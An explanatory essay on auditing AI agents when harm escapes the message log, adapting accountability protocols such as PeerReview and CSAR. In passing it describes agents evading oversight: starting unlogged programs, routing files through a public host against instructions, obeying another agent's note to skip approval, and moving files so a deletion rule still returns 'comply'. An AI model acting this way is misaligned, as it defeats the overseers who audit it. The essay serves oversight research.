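# Auditing AI agents that cause harm outside the message log

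## What an agent's message log records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act on other systems as well as produce text. Agents now write and test code, sort documents, fill in web forms and change bookings, often for long stretches with nobody watching each step. When an agent does damage, someone has to establish what it did, whether that broke a rule and who is responsible. The obvious place to start is the log of messages between the model and the software around it.

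Distributed computing, the study of machines that work together by exchanging messages, has an older version of this problem. Its accountability protocols detect a misbehaving machine by checking the signed messages it exchanged with others. This works well when the messages capture all the relevant behavior, but an AI agent also acts on files, accounts and sometimes motors, and those actions can cause harm that no message records.

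### One tool call from request to output

An agent's harness is the software that runs it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses the word broadly, for the whole layer that connects a model's output to the outside world, including permissions, memory, policy checks and recovery. The harness's most important jobs for auditing are running the agent, passing on its tool calls and, normally, writing the log.

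A model by itself only emits text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the model emits a structured request and other software carries it out. That software, the harness, sends the model the user's instruction and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the form its arguments must take. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments. It might name a shell tool, which runs typed commands on a computer, and give the command "run cleanup.py" as the argument. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that each call also carries an identifier so that the harness can match the result to the call. The harness runs the command, collects the result, called the tool output, and sends the model a new request containing the conversation so far, the call and the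 output. The model reads the output as more text and either makes another call or gives its final answer.

The model learns about its own action only from the tool's output. Anthropic notes that the model never receives the code behind a tool, only the tool's description and the result. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and returns an account of what ran. A harness that logs such a call records Anthropic's report of an operation that the harness did not run.

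The message log, also called a trace or trajectory, is the harness's record of prompts, model replies, tool calls and tool outputs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of such logs in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. They found that most logging mechanisms sit inside the agent's own runtime, while a smaller group observes calls at the boundary with tools, networks or the operating system. The logs they surveyed commonly preserve inputs, outputs and timings, but much less often preserve the permissions under which an agent acted.

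A deployed log may hold less than the definition includes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, a coding agent, has built-in recording around each model request and tool execution. But Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, reports that users must turn on its export, and that the export redacts prompts and tool arguments unless they change further settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for such records, also makes message content opt-in. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a full trajectory can expose sensitive data, which is a reasonable motive for recording less, but it leaves the auditor with less evidence.

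### The cleanup script

In a hypothetical case, a company tells its document agent to clear an old project folder. The agent writes a short program, cleanup.py, and runs it. The log holds the instruction, the call "run cleanup.py" and the output "exit code 0", but not the script's contents, because the harness does not keep the text of files the agent writes. The script deleted 214 files, 12 of them another team's, and sent one to an outside server. Company policy forbids agents from deleting other teams' files or sending documents outside.

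An exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, and zero conventionally means that it reported no error. A script that deleted nothing could also return zero. The deletions and the upload are effects, meaning changes outside the conversation, and the log doesn't record them.

Keeping the script's text would help an auditor only partly. The auditor could see that the script deletes every file whose name matches a pattern, and could probably find the line that uploads. But the script does not record what the folder contained that evening, so its text alone would not show which files matched. The instruction "clear the old project folder" is also too vague to establish whether the agent exceeded its orders. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes an agent that takes "clean up old records" as authority for bulk deletion, using tools that declare no side effects.

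*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls an action covered if it appears in the record, and recoverable only if enough fields survive to reconstruct it. "Run cleanup.py" is covered but not recoverable. The paper also shows formally that if a machine-checkable policy depends on a field that is missing from every recorded step that could bear on it, checking the policy against the log returns "undecidable" instead of "comply" or "violate". The rule about other teams' files depends on the path and owner of each deleted file. No entry in the cleanup log has either, so the log is equally consistent with compliance and violation, and more entries of the same form would not change the result.

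### Five kinds of gap

An unlogged channel is any route by which an agent causes an effect or influences another agent without the message log recording it. These channels account for most of what a log can miss. The rest is lost when a message passes through the harness but the harness doesn't record it faithfully. The table gives an invented example of each kind of gap.

| Gap | Case |
|---|---|
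| A logged call whose effects nobody recorded | The log holds "run cleanup.py" but none of the 214 deletions. |
| An action outside the recorded path | The script starts a second agent program with logging off, which goes on deleting files overnight. |
| Influence between agents through shared files | The agent leaves a note in a shared folder, and another agent follows it the next morning. |
| A physical effect | A warehouse agent's call to move a robot arm returns "done", and the arm has crushed a crate. |
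| An entry that the harness dropped or altered | A tool output warns that 12 files belong to another team, and the harness saves the output without the warning. |

A message log records an agent's calls but can miss their effects. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentSpy* that the smallest unit in a trajectory is a single action. When an agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the trajectory records only the command, not the files the script read or the hosts it contacted. The script runs as a separate process, and *AgentSight* (2025) describes application-level tracing as unable to capture what happens outside the application's own process.

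A list of the agent's tools also does little to narrow down what may have happened. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) reports an exercise in which a commercial coding agent listed every tool available to it in one session and sorted them by effect into ten broad classes, from writing a file to reaching a person. The shell tool alone could produce effects in five of the ten classes. This figure is more an illustration than a measurement, since it comes from a single session and the agent did the sorting, but anyone who has used a shell will find it believable.

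*Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) examined 51 cases in which a flaw in open-source software took effect inside an agent system. In 32 cases, the effect remained identifiable in what the model read. In another 15, some sign of it entered the tool's return path but disappeared when the host software processed it. In the other four, the tool result contained no sign of it. A log of raw tool outputs would therefore have held some sign of the effect in 47 cases, while a log of what the model read would have held one in 32. These cases involved software vulnerabilities rather than harmful actions by agents, so the proportions may not apply to cases like the cleanup script.

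Even the logged call can differ from the call that ran. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces commands through the several programs that handle them between the harness and their target, any of which can remove a quotation mark or truncate a long line. In production sessions on Windows, Claude Code's shell tool changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. The trajectory contains the text the agent sent and the result that came back, but not what the target program received.

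An action outside the recorded path is harder to audit. The command "run cleanup.py" at least leaves a log entry that the auditor can investigate. The second agent program in the table makes its own model requests through its own harness, so they don't appear in the first agent's log, which ends when that agent's session ends.

Agents can influence one another through shared files without an auditor noticing, even when every agent has a log. Bühler and colleagues recount a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. Several agents were building a spreadsheet together and had been told to use only local files. A faulty environment kept them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. Each agent's log could in principle record its own upload or download. Unless the agents also mentioned the file in messages to one another, an auditor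 would have to match the upload to the download to see that one agent's work had reached the next.

When an agent acts on the physical world, the tool output in its log usually comes from a controller and records that a command finished. If the agent uses a robot arm to move a crate, "done" can be accurate about the arm's motors without showing the auditor what happened to the crate.

A log can lose an entry without anyone intending it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved a record containing neither the reply nor its own refusal. The missing calls had never been carried out, but the saved file looked complete and orderly, as would a file from a harness that lost calls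 it had carried out. *Hearsay* sorts such defects into omissions, rewrites and fabrications (entries for things that never happened).

### Auditing, monitoring and the two meanings of completeness

Auditing takes place after the event. Nian and colleagues define it as reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility from the available evidence. Monitoring takes place during the run, to allow intervention. A monitor could have held "run cleanup.py" for a person's approval while all 214 files still existed, whereas an auditor the following week can only establish that they are gone. The monitor acts earlier, but if it reads only messages, it has the same uninformative call as the auditor and does not yet have the exit code. An auditor can use evidence that turned up later, such as a backup or a complaint from the other team, but cannot add fields that the log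 did not capture.

Accountability requires a procedure in which someone can question the operator and demand a remedy. A log may serve as evidence in that procedure, but Shi and DiFranzo found little documentation of the rest of it. They examined 63 public papers and documents on agents, of which 37 clearly described monitoring traces. Only two clearly described recovery from a wrong action, and only one clearly described a way for affected people to challenge such an action.

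Integrity is the property that a record has not changed since it was written. One common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Nian and colleagues rank protection from none, through append-only storage and hash chains, to digital signatures that a third party can verify. These methods protect entries only after they are written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then had aider falsify the log during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had not written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody changed the entries after the harness wrote them. A hash chain on the cleanup log would likewise show that its three items were unaltered, but the deletion would still be missing from the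 log.

Record completeness is a different property, which means that every event of a stated kind was written down. The cleanup log, for example, may be complete for tool calls but leave out every file deletion. A missing entry is also hard to interpret. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a log shows an agent reading customer records and then sending an email, but omits that a policy check blocked the first version and a person approved the second. An auditor reading this log cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules throughout or tried to get around them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure of coverage does not distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred but was not recorded.

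In distributed computing, "detection completeness" is the guarantee that every fault of a stated class is eventually detected. A fault is a departure from what a protocol, a reference program or a stated policy requires. PeerReview, a protocol in which machines check one another's message logs, offers a guarantee of this sort for faults that affect the messages other machines receive. A system can have detection completeness without a complete record, or the reverse. A company can keep a perfect record that nobody checks, and a protocol can catch every fault in its class but miss the loss of another team's 12 files because that loss falls outside the class.

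The cleanup case could be settled by an outside record, one written by something that the agent and its harness do not control, such as the file server's own list of deletions. An auditor who sees only messages has no such list, and no disk image, network capture or camera footage. That auditor may have the harness's log, and perhaps copies of the same messages kept by other parties. The question is which of the five gaps can be detected from those records.

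## How a message-based protocol detects a fault

An auditor who sees only messages can still prove some faults if the parties sign what they send and log it in order. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a protocol based on this idea for distributed systems whose machines belong to different owners. Each machine, or node, keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Other nodes fetch the log, run a trusted copy of the node's program on the logged inputs, and compare the results with the logged outputs. A mismatch shows that the node did not follow its program, and the signed log is evidence that anyone can check.

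In the paper's toy example, every node owns 10 units of some resource, such as storage space. A client asks a server for k units by sending the message REQUEST k. If the server has at least k units free, it must answer GRANT k and subtract k from its stock. Otherwise it holds the request until enough units are free. A client that has finished with its k units sends RELEASE k.

Suppose server B has 10 units to allocate. Client C asks for 5, and B grants them. Client A then asks for 8. B has only 5 left and should hold the request, but it answers GRANT 8, so it has now promised 13 units. A and C have each received a proper answer to a proper request, so neither can detect the fault without seeing the other's messages.

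### Signed logs

B's log is a numbered list. Entry k has a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ (such as SEND or RECV, for a message sent or received) and some content cₖ. With each entry B stores a hash:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The double bars mean that the pieces are joined end to end. Since hₖ₋₁ is an input to hₖ, a change to entry 1 alters all the hashes after it.

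B could still rewrite the whole log and recalculate every hash. PeerReview prevents this by making B sign its hashes and hand them out. An authenticator is B's signature on the pair (sₖ, hₖ), and it commits B to entry k and everything before it. If B later cannot produce a log that leads to that hash, whoever holds the authenticator can prove that B tampered with its log.

Nodes exchange authenticators with every message. Before C sends REQUEST 5, it logs the send and attaches the entry's sequence number, the previous hash and C's signature to the message. B calculates the hash that C's new entry must have and discards the message if the signature does not match. Otherwise, B logs the receipt together with C's authenticator and returns an acknowledgment with an authenticator for B's new entry. B cannot later invent a request from C, because a RECV entry is valid only if it contains C's authenticator.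 B also cannot deny receiving the request, because C holds B's acknowledgment.

This protects better than the hash chain that Dai and colleagues added to aider's log, which only aider wrote. A false entry in B's log about a message from C contradicts a signature that C holds. The protection therefore covers only messages exchanged with a correct node, one that follows the protocol and so keeps and forwards its evidence.

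### Forks, replay and silence

B's best way to cheat is to keep two logs, one with only A's request and grant and the other with only C's, so that each looks correct on its own. To catch this, A and C forward B's authenticators to B's witnesses, the nodes assigned to check B. A witness takes the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and demands all the log entries between them. If B has kept a single log, those entries form one chain that passes through every hash B has signed. But if B has signed different hashes for entry 2 in the two logs, no single chain can contain both, and the signatures prove that B forked its log.

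The witnesses also extract from B's log the authenticators that B received from other nodes and send them to those nodes' witnesses. Otherwise B could shield a misbehaving client by accepting its messages and never passing on its signatures.

Once B has to keep a single log, a witness can easily find B's double promise. The witness fetches the entries since the last audit, starts the reference program (the trusted copy of B's software) from a saved snapshot, and feeds it the logged inputs.

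| Entry | B's log | Free units in the replay | What the reference program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received REQUEST 5 from C | 10 | Grants 5 |
| 2 | Sent GRANT 5 to C | 5 | Output matches |
| 3 | Received REQUEST 8 from A | 5 | Holds the request |
| 4 | Sent GRANT 8 to A | 5 | Sends nothing, so the log does not match |

The reference program is deterministic, so the same starting state and inputs always give the same outputs. The mismatch at entry 4 therefore shows that B deviated from the program. The witness sends the log segment and B's authenticator to other nodes, which can replay the segment themselves.

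A silent node is harder to judge, because it may be faulty or the network may be slow. If A sends B a message and gets no acknowledgment, A marks B as suspected and sends a challenge to B's witnesses, who forward it to B. B clears itself by answering. The challenge must contain enough evidence to convince a third party that a correct node could answer it. It may be the unacknowledged message, or two of B's authenticators with a demand for the log entries between them.

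Every node also periodically fetches the evidence that other nodes' witnesses have collected. A node that finds an open challenge against B suspects B, and a node that finds proof that B misbehaved exposes B. All correct nodes therefore reach the same verdict, including those that have never exchanged a message with B.

### The two guarantees

PeerReview is guaranteed to detect only some faults. In an expanded version of the paper, Haeberlen and colleagues define these faults using message histories. The history of a message is the sequence of events at its sender up to and including the sending. A message is observable if a correct node receives it, or if it leads through a chain of later messages to one that a correct node receives.

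A node i is detectably faulty with respect to an observable message m that it sent if i's program could not have produced the history of m. It is also detectably faulty if it sent another observable message m′ and neither message's history is an earlier part of the other's. B's forked log is an example. The accomplices of i with respect to m are the nodes that m, or m′ if there is one, causally affected. A node is detectably ignorant if it is not detectably faulty but never acknowledges some message that a correct node sent it.

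A node j exposes i when j holds proof that i misbehaved. It suspects i while i has failed to acknowledge a message or answer a challenge, and withdraws the suspicion once i does so. With these terms, the guarantees are:

- Completeness: eventually, every correct node suspects every detectably ignorant node forever. If a node i is detectably faulty with respect to a message m, then eventually every correct node exposes some faulty accomplice of i with respect to m, or suspects that accomplice forever.
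- Accuracy: no correct node suspects another correct node forever, and no correct node ever exposes a correct node.

Completeness here means detection completeness. It guarantees that some faulty accomplice will eventually be detected, but this need not be the node that caused the fault. The accomplices must include i itself, because otherwise the guarantee would not cover a bad message that i sent directly to a correct node. If C sends B an improper request and B conceals it, the other nodes may end up with evidence against B and none against C. "Eventually" also sets no deadline. Haeberlen and colleagues note that accountability alone is not sufficient where a fault does irrecoverable damage, and their examples are deleting every copy of a file and dispensing cash from a machine. The cleanup agent's 214 deletions would be such a case if nobody had a backup.

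The guarantees depend on six assumptions. Each node's program is deterministic. A message between correct nodes eventually arrives if the sender resends it enough times. The hash function has no exploitable weakness. Each node has a signing key bound to a unique identity, since otherwise an exposed node could return under a new name. Witnesses have a reference program for each node they check, and can save and restore that program's state. Finally, among each node and its witnesses, at least one is correct.

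If only the last assumption fails, PeerReview may miss faults, but it never exposes a correct node. A failure of determinism is more serious because a correct node may then fail its replay. Ordinary software often needs changes before it is deterministic. The Linux file system that Haeberlen and colleagues used placed data on disk partly at random, and they had to write a 467-line patch to the operating system to make the placement repeatable.

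### How many witnesses, and at what cost

Suppose a system has N nodes, of which at most a fraction φ is faulty. Each node then needs φN witnesses, rounded up, to guarantee that every faulty node has at least one correct witness. With 1,000 nodes and at most 10% faulty, that is 100 witnesses per node. The number falls sharply if the designer accepts a small probability P_f that some node has only faulty witnesses.

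A random set of ψ witnesses is entirely faulty with probability of about φ^ψ. The chance that at least one of N nodes has such a set is then 1 − (1 − φ^ψ)^N. Requiring this to be at most P_f and solving for ψ gives

ψ = ⌈ ln(1 − (1 − P_f)^(1/N)) / ln φ ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Take N = 1,000, φ = 0.1 and P_f = one in a million. The term (1 − P_f)^(1/N) is almost exactly 1 − 10⁻⁹, so the numerator is ln 10⁻⁹, or about −20.72. Dividing by ln 0.1, about −2.303, gives 9 witnesses. With 10% of nodes faulty, ten times as many nodes would need only one witness more.

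The calculation assumes that the witnesses' faults are independent, which is fair for computers with unrelated owners. If one company runs an AI agent and all nine of its witnesses, a single decision by that company could make all ten faulty, and the formula would no longer apply.

Forwarding authenticators between witness sets is expensive too. Two sets of nine can require 81 transmissions for one check. The remedy is again to accept a small probability P_m, this time of missing a given instance of misbehavior, and to send each authenticator only with probability

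ξ = (1 − P_m^(1/ψ²)) / (1 − φ)²

With nine witnesses, 10% faulty nodes and a P_m of one in a million, ξ is about 0.19, which reduces the 81 transmissions to about 16 on average. This value of ξ comes from the formula that follows from the derivation in the expanded version. The conference paper has 1 − P_m in place of P_m, which would make ξ far too small.

Haeberlen and colleagues measured how much PeerReview slowed working systems. On a network file server, a request that did nothing took 78 microseconds on average without PeerReview and 1,624 with it. Signatures accounted for nearly all of the increase, since the same request took 144 microseconds with dummy signatures. When four file servers audited one another, with two witnesses for each, each server's throughput fell to about a third because it had to replay two other servers' work as well as do its own. Postponing audits until quiet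 periods restored almost full speed during short bursts.

In ePOST, a peer-to-peer email system, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Each node's log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour. With the strict guarantee and 10% faulty nodes, the system could have grown to about 130 nodes on the home connections of the time. With the two probabilistic relaxations, the extrapolated limit was above 10,000 nodes.

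The team also planted faults. In the email system, three nodes held all the full copies of an object in the main store and claimed that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply. In a video-streaming system where clients had to forward data to one another, a client that refused to forward anything stopped receiving the stream. Another client, which forwarded data only when its witnesses challenged it, still received most of the stream but had to send more traffic than an honest client.

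### A language model in the node's place

A witness might replay two main parts of an AI agent, the model and the harness. The harness, unlike the model, is ordinary software. If its log records the model's replies and the tool outputs as inputs, each signed by whoever supplied it, a witness can replay the harness without running a model. The replay would expose an operator who had modified the harness to drop the warning about another team's 12 files. It would not catch a defect in the official version, because the reference program would drop the same warning.

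When a witness replays the harness, it assumes that the model really produced the call "run cleanup.py". To check this, the witness has to replay the model too, but the model's output is usually not deterministic. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it usually draws one at random. Suppose an agent's model gives a 70% chance to running a script and a 30% chance to deleting files one by one. Two honest runs from the same prompt would then differ 42% of the time. A witness that treated every difference as a fault would regularly expose correct agents, which PeerReview's accuracy guarantee forbids.

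PeerReview handles randomness by logging the seed, the number from which a pseudo-random generator calculates all its later values. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) explains why this is unsafe. Anyone who learns the seed can predict the node's future choices. Internet providers, for example, bill some customers by sampling their traffic at random, and a customer who knew the sampling times could hold traffic back until each sample had passed. If the node may pick a new seed after each audit, it can also choose one that produces favorable values. An attacker who knew an AI agent's coming random values and had a copy of its model could try prompts in private until one produced a harmful call.

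CSAR makes each random value checkable after use while keeping later ones unpredictable to others. The node and its witnesses begin with a joint coin toss. Each publishes the hash of a random number, then reveals the number, and they combine the numbers into a starting value s₀. As long as one of them is honest, nobody can steer the result. The node also has a function f that anyone can compute forwards but only the node can compute backwards. CSAR uses cubing modulo the product of two secret primes. The node then calculates

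sᵢ = f⁻¹(sᵢ₋₁) and rᵢ = H(sᵢ)

The node uses rᵢ as its random value and puts sᵢ in the log. An auditor checks that f(sᵢ) = sᵢ₋₁ and that hashing sᵢ gives rᵢ. Only one value of sᵢ passes both checks, so the node cannot choose its random value. Nobody else can calculate the next one. The full protocol adds further hashing between blocks of steps, which the security proof requires.

Backes and colleagues measured 19 microseconds to generate a value and 6.1 to verify it. At one value per token, a 1,000-token reply would take about 19 extra milliseconds to generate on 2009 hardware. A weakness that matters more for agents is that the node can predict its own future values. An operator could see that the coming draws would make the model refuse a task, and insert a harmless extra call to use them up. The log would contain that call, but it would count as a fault only if some rule forbade it.

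Besides randomness, replay is complicated by programs' dependence on timing and on other events that their programmers never thought to log. To handle these, PeerReview requires changes to the application's source code. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids those changes by running unmodified software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose monitor can record outside events such as timer interrupts along with the messages. An auditor replays the entire machine from a known-good copy. The auditor does not have to trust the monitor, because a false log must either contradict the authenticators or fail to reproduce the messages.

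Haeberlen and colleagues tested the idea on cheating in Counterstrike, a multiplayer shooting game. Each player's own computer keeps track of that player's ammunition, so a cheat that keeps refilling the count can send shots that look normal to everyone else. When an auditor replays the log on an unmodified copy of the game, the ammunition runs out and the copy stops firing, so its messages no longer match the log. They downloaded 26 existing cheats and found that their method could detect all of them without advance knowledge of how they worked. The method lowered the frame rate from 158 to 137 frames per second, added about 5 milliseconds to the network delay, and produced a compressed log of about 148 megabytes per hour.

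An auditor can save work on long runs by replaying only some segments. But a fault in an unchecked segment may permanently alter the machine's state, and every later segment will then replay correctly from the altered state. For example, if an AI agent keeps notes between sessions and writes a false one during an unaudited session, later sessions that rely on that note will pass the audit.

The paper counts a machine as correct if the reference machine *can* produce the same network output from the same starting state and network inputs. This is a demanding test for a game, because no sequence of legitimate events yields unlimited ammunition. But it can rule out almost nothing for a language model, because every token has some chance of being drawn unless the software cuts off unlikely ones, so nearly any reply is possible. An operator could forge a reply and then log a set of random draws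 that fits it. Replay of a sampled model therefore needs draws that the operator could not choose, which CSAR supplies.

Two runs of a model may produce different replies even when the random draws are fixed. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the standard 64-bit format, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) comes out as 1. Software that serves a model processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can affect the order of the additions. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but when a random draw falls very close to the boundary between two tokens, a tiny difference changes the token, and the rest of the reply may then diverge.

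One solution is to make inference (running the model) fully deterministic. The serving software uses the same order of operations for every batch size, and the log records the model version, software version, hardware type and random draws. A witness with the same setup should then get exactly the same tokens, so PeerReview's test works again. Inference becomes somewhat slower, since the fastest order of operations often depends on the batch. Witnesses also need matching hardware.

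The alternative is to tolerate small differences and test them statistically. The witness feeds the logged reply through the model, instead of generating its own, and checks which token the logged draw would have selected at each position. If an honest run disagrees with the witness at about 2 positions in 1,000, and a cheaper model substituted for the advertised one disagrees at 50, a limit of 15 would separate them well. Counting disagreements would not catch an operator who changed one file path in one tool call, so the witness also has to check how close each disagreement was. Rounding can change which token is selected when the draw is next to the boundary between two tokens, but it cannot explain a token to which the model gave almost no chance.

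Statistical checking weakens the verdict, however. PeerReview exposes a node only on proof, so it never exposes a correct one. A statistical test sometimes raises false alarms. If it did so once in a million audits, a service that ran a million audits a day would wrongly accuse about one correct party daily. An auditor could treat a failed test as grounds for suspicion and look for other evidence, but should not treat it as proof.

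Replacing an ordinary program with a model also changes the time and computation a PeerReview-style audit needs. Nian and colleagues put the typical delay of a model call at 1 to 30 seconds, so the 1.5 milliseconds for signatures hardly matters. Replay needs the most computation, because nine witnesses would each have to run the model on every call they checked. Feeding an existing reply through a model is quicker than generating one, but the witnesses would still need the model's weights, or access to someone they trusted who had them. They would also see everything in the prompts. Haeberlen and colleagues advised that witnesses should not replay any part of a system that handles private information, and for many agents that would exclude most of the log.

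### Written policies in place of a reference program

If all of this works, an auditor learns that a particular model, given a particular prompt, produced the call "run cleanup.py". The auditor can also replay the model with a changed prompt to test what caused the call. Neither result shows whether the call was acceptable. In the toy protocol, the reference program defines correct behavior because its programmers wrote the rule about free units into it. Nobody has written a program that gives the correct action for every request an agent might receive. If the model is used as its own reference, every faithful run counts as correct, including one that deletes another team's files.

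The standard has to come from somewhere else. PeerReview describes the signed log and the replay as separate components, and suggests that some systems could keep the log and check it against a written specification instead. For an AI agent, the specification is the operator's policy. The auditor then no longer needs to run the model, but needs a log that contains every fact the policy mentions.

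This requirement is why the verdict on the cleanup log is "undecidable". Nian and colleagues state it as a proposition about structural, or machine-checkable, policies such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Let π be such a policy and F_π the set of fields it requires. Let S_π be the set of steps in the run whose recorded fields could help decide π, and assume S_π is not empty. For each step s, let F̂(s; L) be the fields about s that an auditor can recover from the log L. If some field f in F_π is missing from F̂(s; L) for every step s in S_π, then π(L) = ⊥, where ⊥ means undecidable.

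By definition, the auditor can decide π only if the recoverable fields of all the relevant steps together include every field in F_π. The field f belongs to F_π but appears in none of those steps, so the auditor cannot decide π.

Nian and colleagues say that their result is not deep, and it does depend mostly on how a required field is defined. Consider the rule "an agent may delete files outside its project folder only with approval". If the log shows that a deleted file was inside the folder, the agent complied, whether or not the log recorded approvals. But if approval counts as a required field and the log doesn't record it, the proposition classifies the case as undecidable. An auditor who applies the proposition should therefore work out which fields each case needs. Even a log with every required field may not settle a case, because it may contain a path in one entry and an owner in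 another without showing who owned the file at that path.

The proposition is still useful before anything goes wrong. A company can list its rules and the fields needed to check each one, then calculate the share of rules it could check from its logs. Suppose the cleanup agent's company forbids agents to delete other teams' files, send documents outside the company, or call the email tool. Its message log records the name of every tool called but not file owners or network destinations, so the company could check only the last of these three rules.

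Many rules that people care about are not structural. Checking "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer", for example, requires a judgment about meaning, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules outside their framework. A checkable rule that replaces one of these may not capture its intent, a problem Haeberlen and colleagues describe as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. Their toy protocol can deadlock, leaving nodes waiting for one another forever, and PeerReview finds no fault because every node is obeying the rules. Similarly, in a shared storage system where users may declare how much space they contribute, a user who declares zero and stores files on everyone else's disks commits no fault. If the protocol sets a minimum contribution, the same conduct becomes a fault that witnesses can expose.

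An agent can likewise stay within the letter of a policy, whether or not it intends to evade it. Suppose the document agent moves the other team's 12 files to a temporary folder that the file server empties every night, instead of deleting them. The agent itself has deleted nothing that belonged to another team, so an audit against the rule would correctly return "comply". The company can extend the rule to moving and overwriting files, but it then also needs a record of every move and overwrite, with the path and the owner, or the new rule will be undecidable.

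## What observed messages cannot show

An audit with a clear rule and an intact, signed log can still miss a violation, because some faults never change a message that an honest party receives. Haeberlen and colleagues list four limits that follow from PeerReview's reliance on messages. All four apply to AI agents, which make some of them worse.

### PeerReview's four limits

PeerReview can detect a fault only if it directly or indirectly affects a message. Haeberlen and colleagues cite an overheating processor and a broken display, which matter little to other nodes as long as the messages stay correct. The same limit applies to the cleanup agent's deletions, because the script would have returned exit code 0 whether or not it deleted another team's files. A witness that replays the harness with "exit code 0" as a logged input gets a match in either case.

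The auditor can still get indirect evidence of the deletions if they affect a later message. If the agent lists the shared folder the next morning and 12 names from an earlier listing are missing, the two listings show that something removed the files in between, but not what removed them.

PeerReview also has difficulty checking whether a node reports its outside inputs truthfully. A faulty weather station might report a light breeze as a gale. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, gives another example, a storage node that claims its disk is full. Replay does not help, because the witness feeds the reported input to the reference program and gets the same output the node reported.

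This limit is more serious for an agent than for most servers, because nearly everything an agent learns during a task comes from outside inputs such as web pages, file contents, sensor readings and the results of its own actions. When the crate-moving robot arm reports "done", the signature proves only that the arm's controller sent the message. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest checking the weather station's readings against nearby stations or a satellite image. A camera over the crate would provide a similar check on the arm's report, but its footage is not in the message log.

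Third, it is hard to tell an omission from a delay. Suppose company policy requires the agent to notify owners when it deletes their files, and two days after a deletion no notice has arrived. The agent may have ignored the rule, or it may still be working through a queue. PeerReview would let the other nodes suspect the agent but not expose it. A rule with a deadline, such as notice within an hour, is easier to check, provided the auditor knows how long delivery can take.

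Disputes over delivery raise a similar problem. *Practical accountability for distributed systems* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel) considers a node that claims to have sent a message and another that denies having received it. Either node may be lying, or the network may have lost the message. A third node cannot tell which, so it sends the message to the receiver as a challenge. For a server this is usually enough, because the work can continue. But if the message was "do not run the cleanup yet", delivering it a week later does not show whether the cleanup agent received it when it was first sent. The auditor could learn more if the sender had raised a challenge at the time.

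Finally, PeerReview cannot detect a fault that only accomplices observe. When B conceals C's improper request in the toy protocol, B is at fault too, because a correct node would have passed on C's signature.

An agent that fails to pass on evidence of another agent's misconduct may have done nothing wrong. Suppose one agent leaves a note in a shared folder telling others to skip the approval step, and a second agent reads it later. The note is a text file, which normally carries no PeerReview signature, and the harness logs it as ordinary tool output. The second agent could follow its harness's program exactly and still have no proof of who wrote the note.

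### Which faults are detectable

These limits apply to message-based detectors in general, not just PeerReview. *The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) sorts every possible fault into four classes and proves that such a detector can find only two of them.

Evidence can rule out possible histories of a system. Let N be the set of all nodes, C a set of correct nodes that pool their evidence, and S a set of suspects. Let φ⁺ be what C can establish from the messages its members sent or received, and let φ± also include what C knows about messages they did not send or receive. For either kind of evidence φ and any set of nodes X, let π(φ, X) be the set of histories that fit φ and in which every node in X follows its program. If this set is empty, at least one node in X is faulty.

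In the paper's example, nodes F and H each send D a number from 1 to 10, and D sends K the sum, which can't exceed 20. The table applies the class definitions to what K alone can observe. Only the case of 23 comes from the paper; the others are illustrations added here.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | π(φ±, N) is not empty | F sends 12, H sends 7, and D passes on 19. K receives a possible sum. |
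| Ambiguous | π(φ±, N) is empty, but π(φ±, C ∪ S) is not | K receives 23 and suspects only D. D may have added correctly if F or H sent too large a number. |
| Omission | π(φ±, C ∪ S) is empty, but π(φ⁺, C ∪ S) is not | F, H and D are all suspects, and K never receives a sum. |
| Commission | π(φ⁺, C ∪ S) is empty | F, H and D are all suspects, and K receives 23. |

A detector can handle omission and commission faults. It can also detect an ambiguous fault if the set of suspects is large enough, but the accusation is then less precise. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov prove that no detector can work for non-observable faults. They construct two histories, one in which every node is correct and one that contains the fault, such that the nodes in C send and receive the same messages in both. Completeness requires those nodes to accuse a suspect in the faulty history, while accuracy requires them not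 to keep accusing it in the correct one. They cannot meet both requirements because they have no information that distinguishes the two histories.

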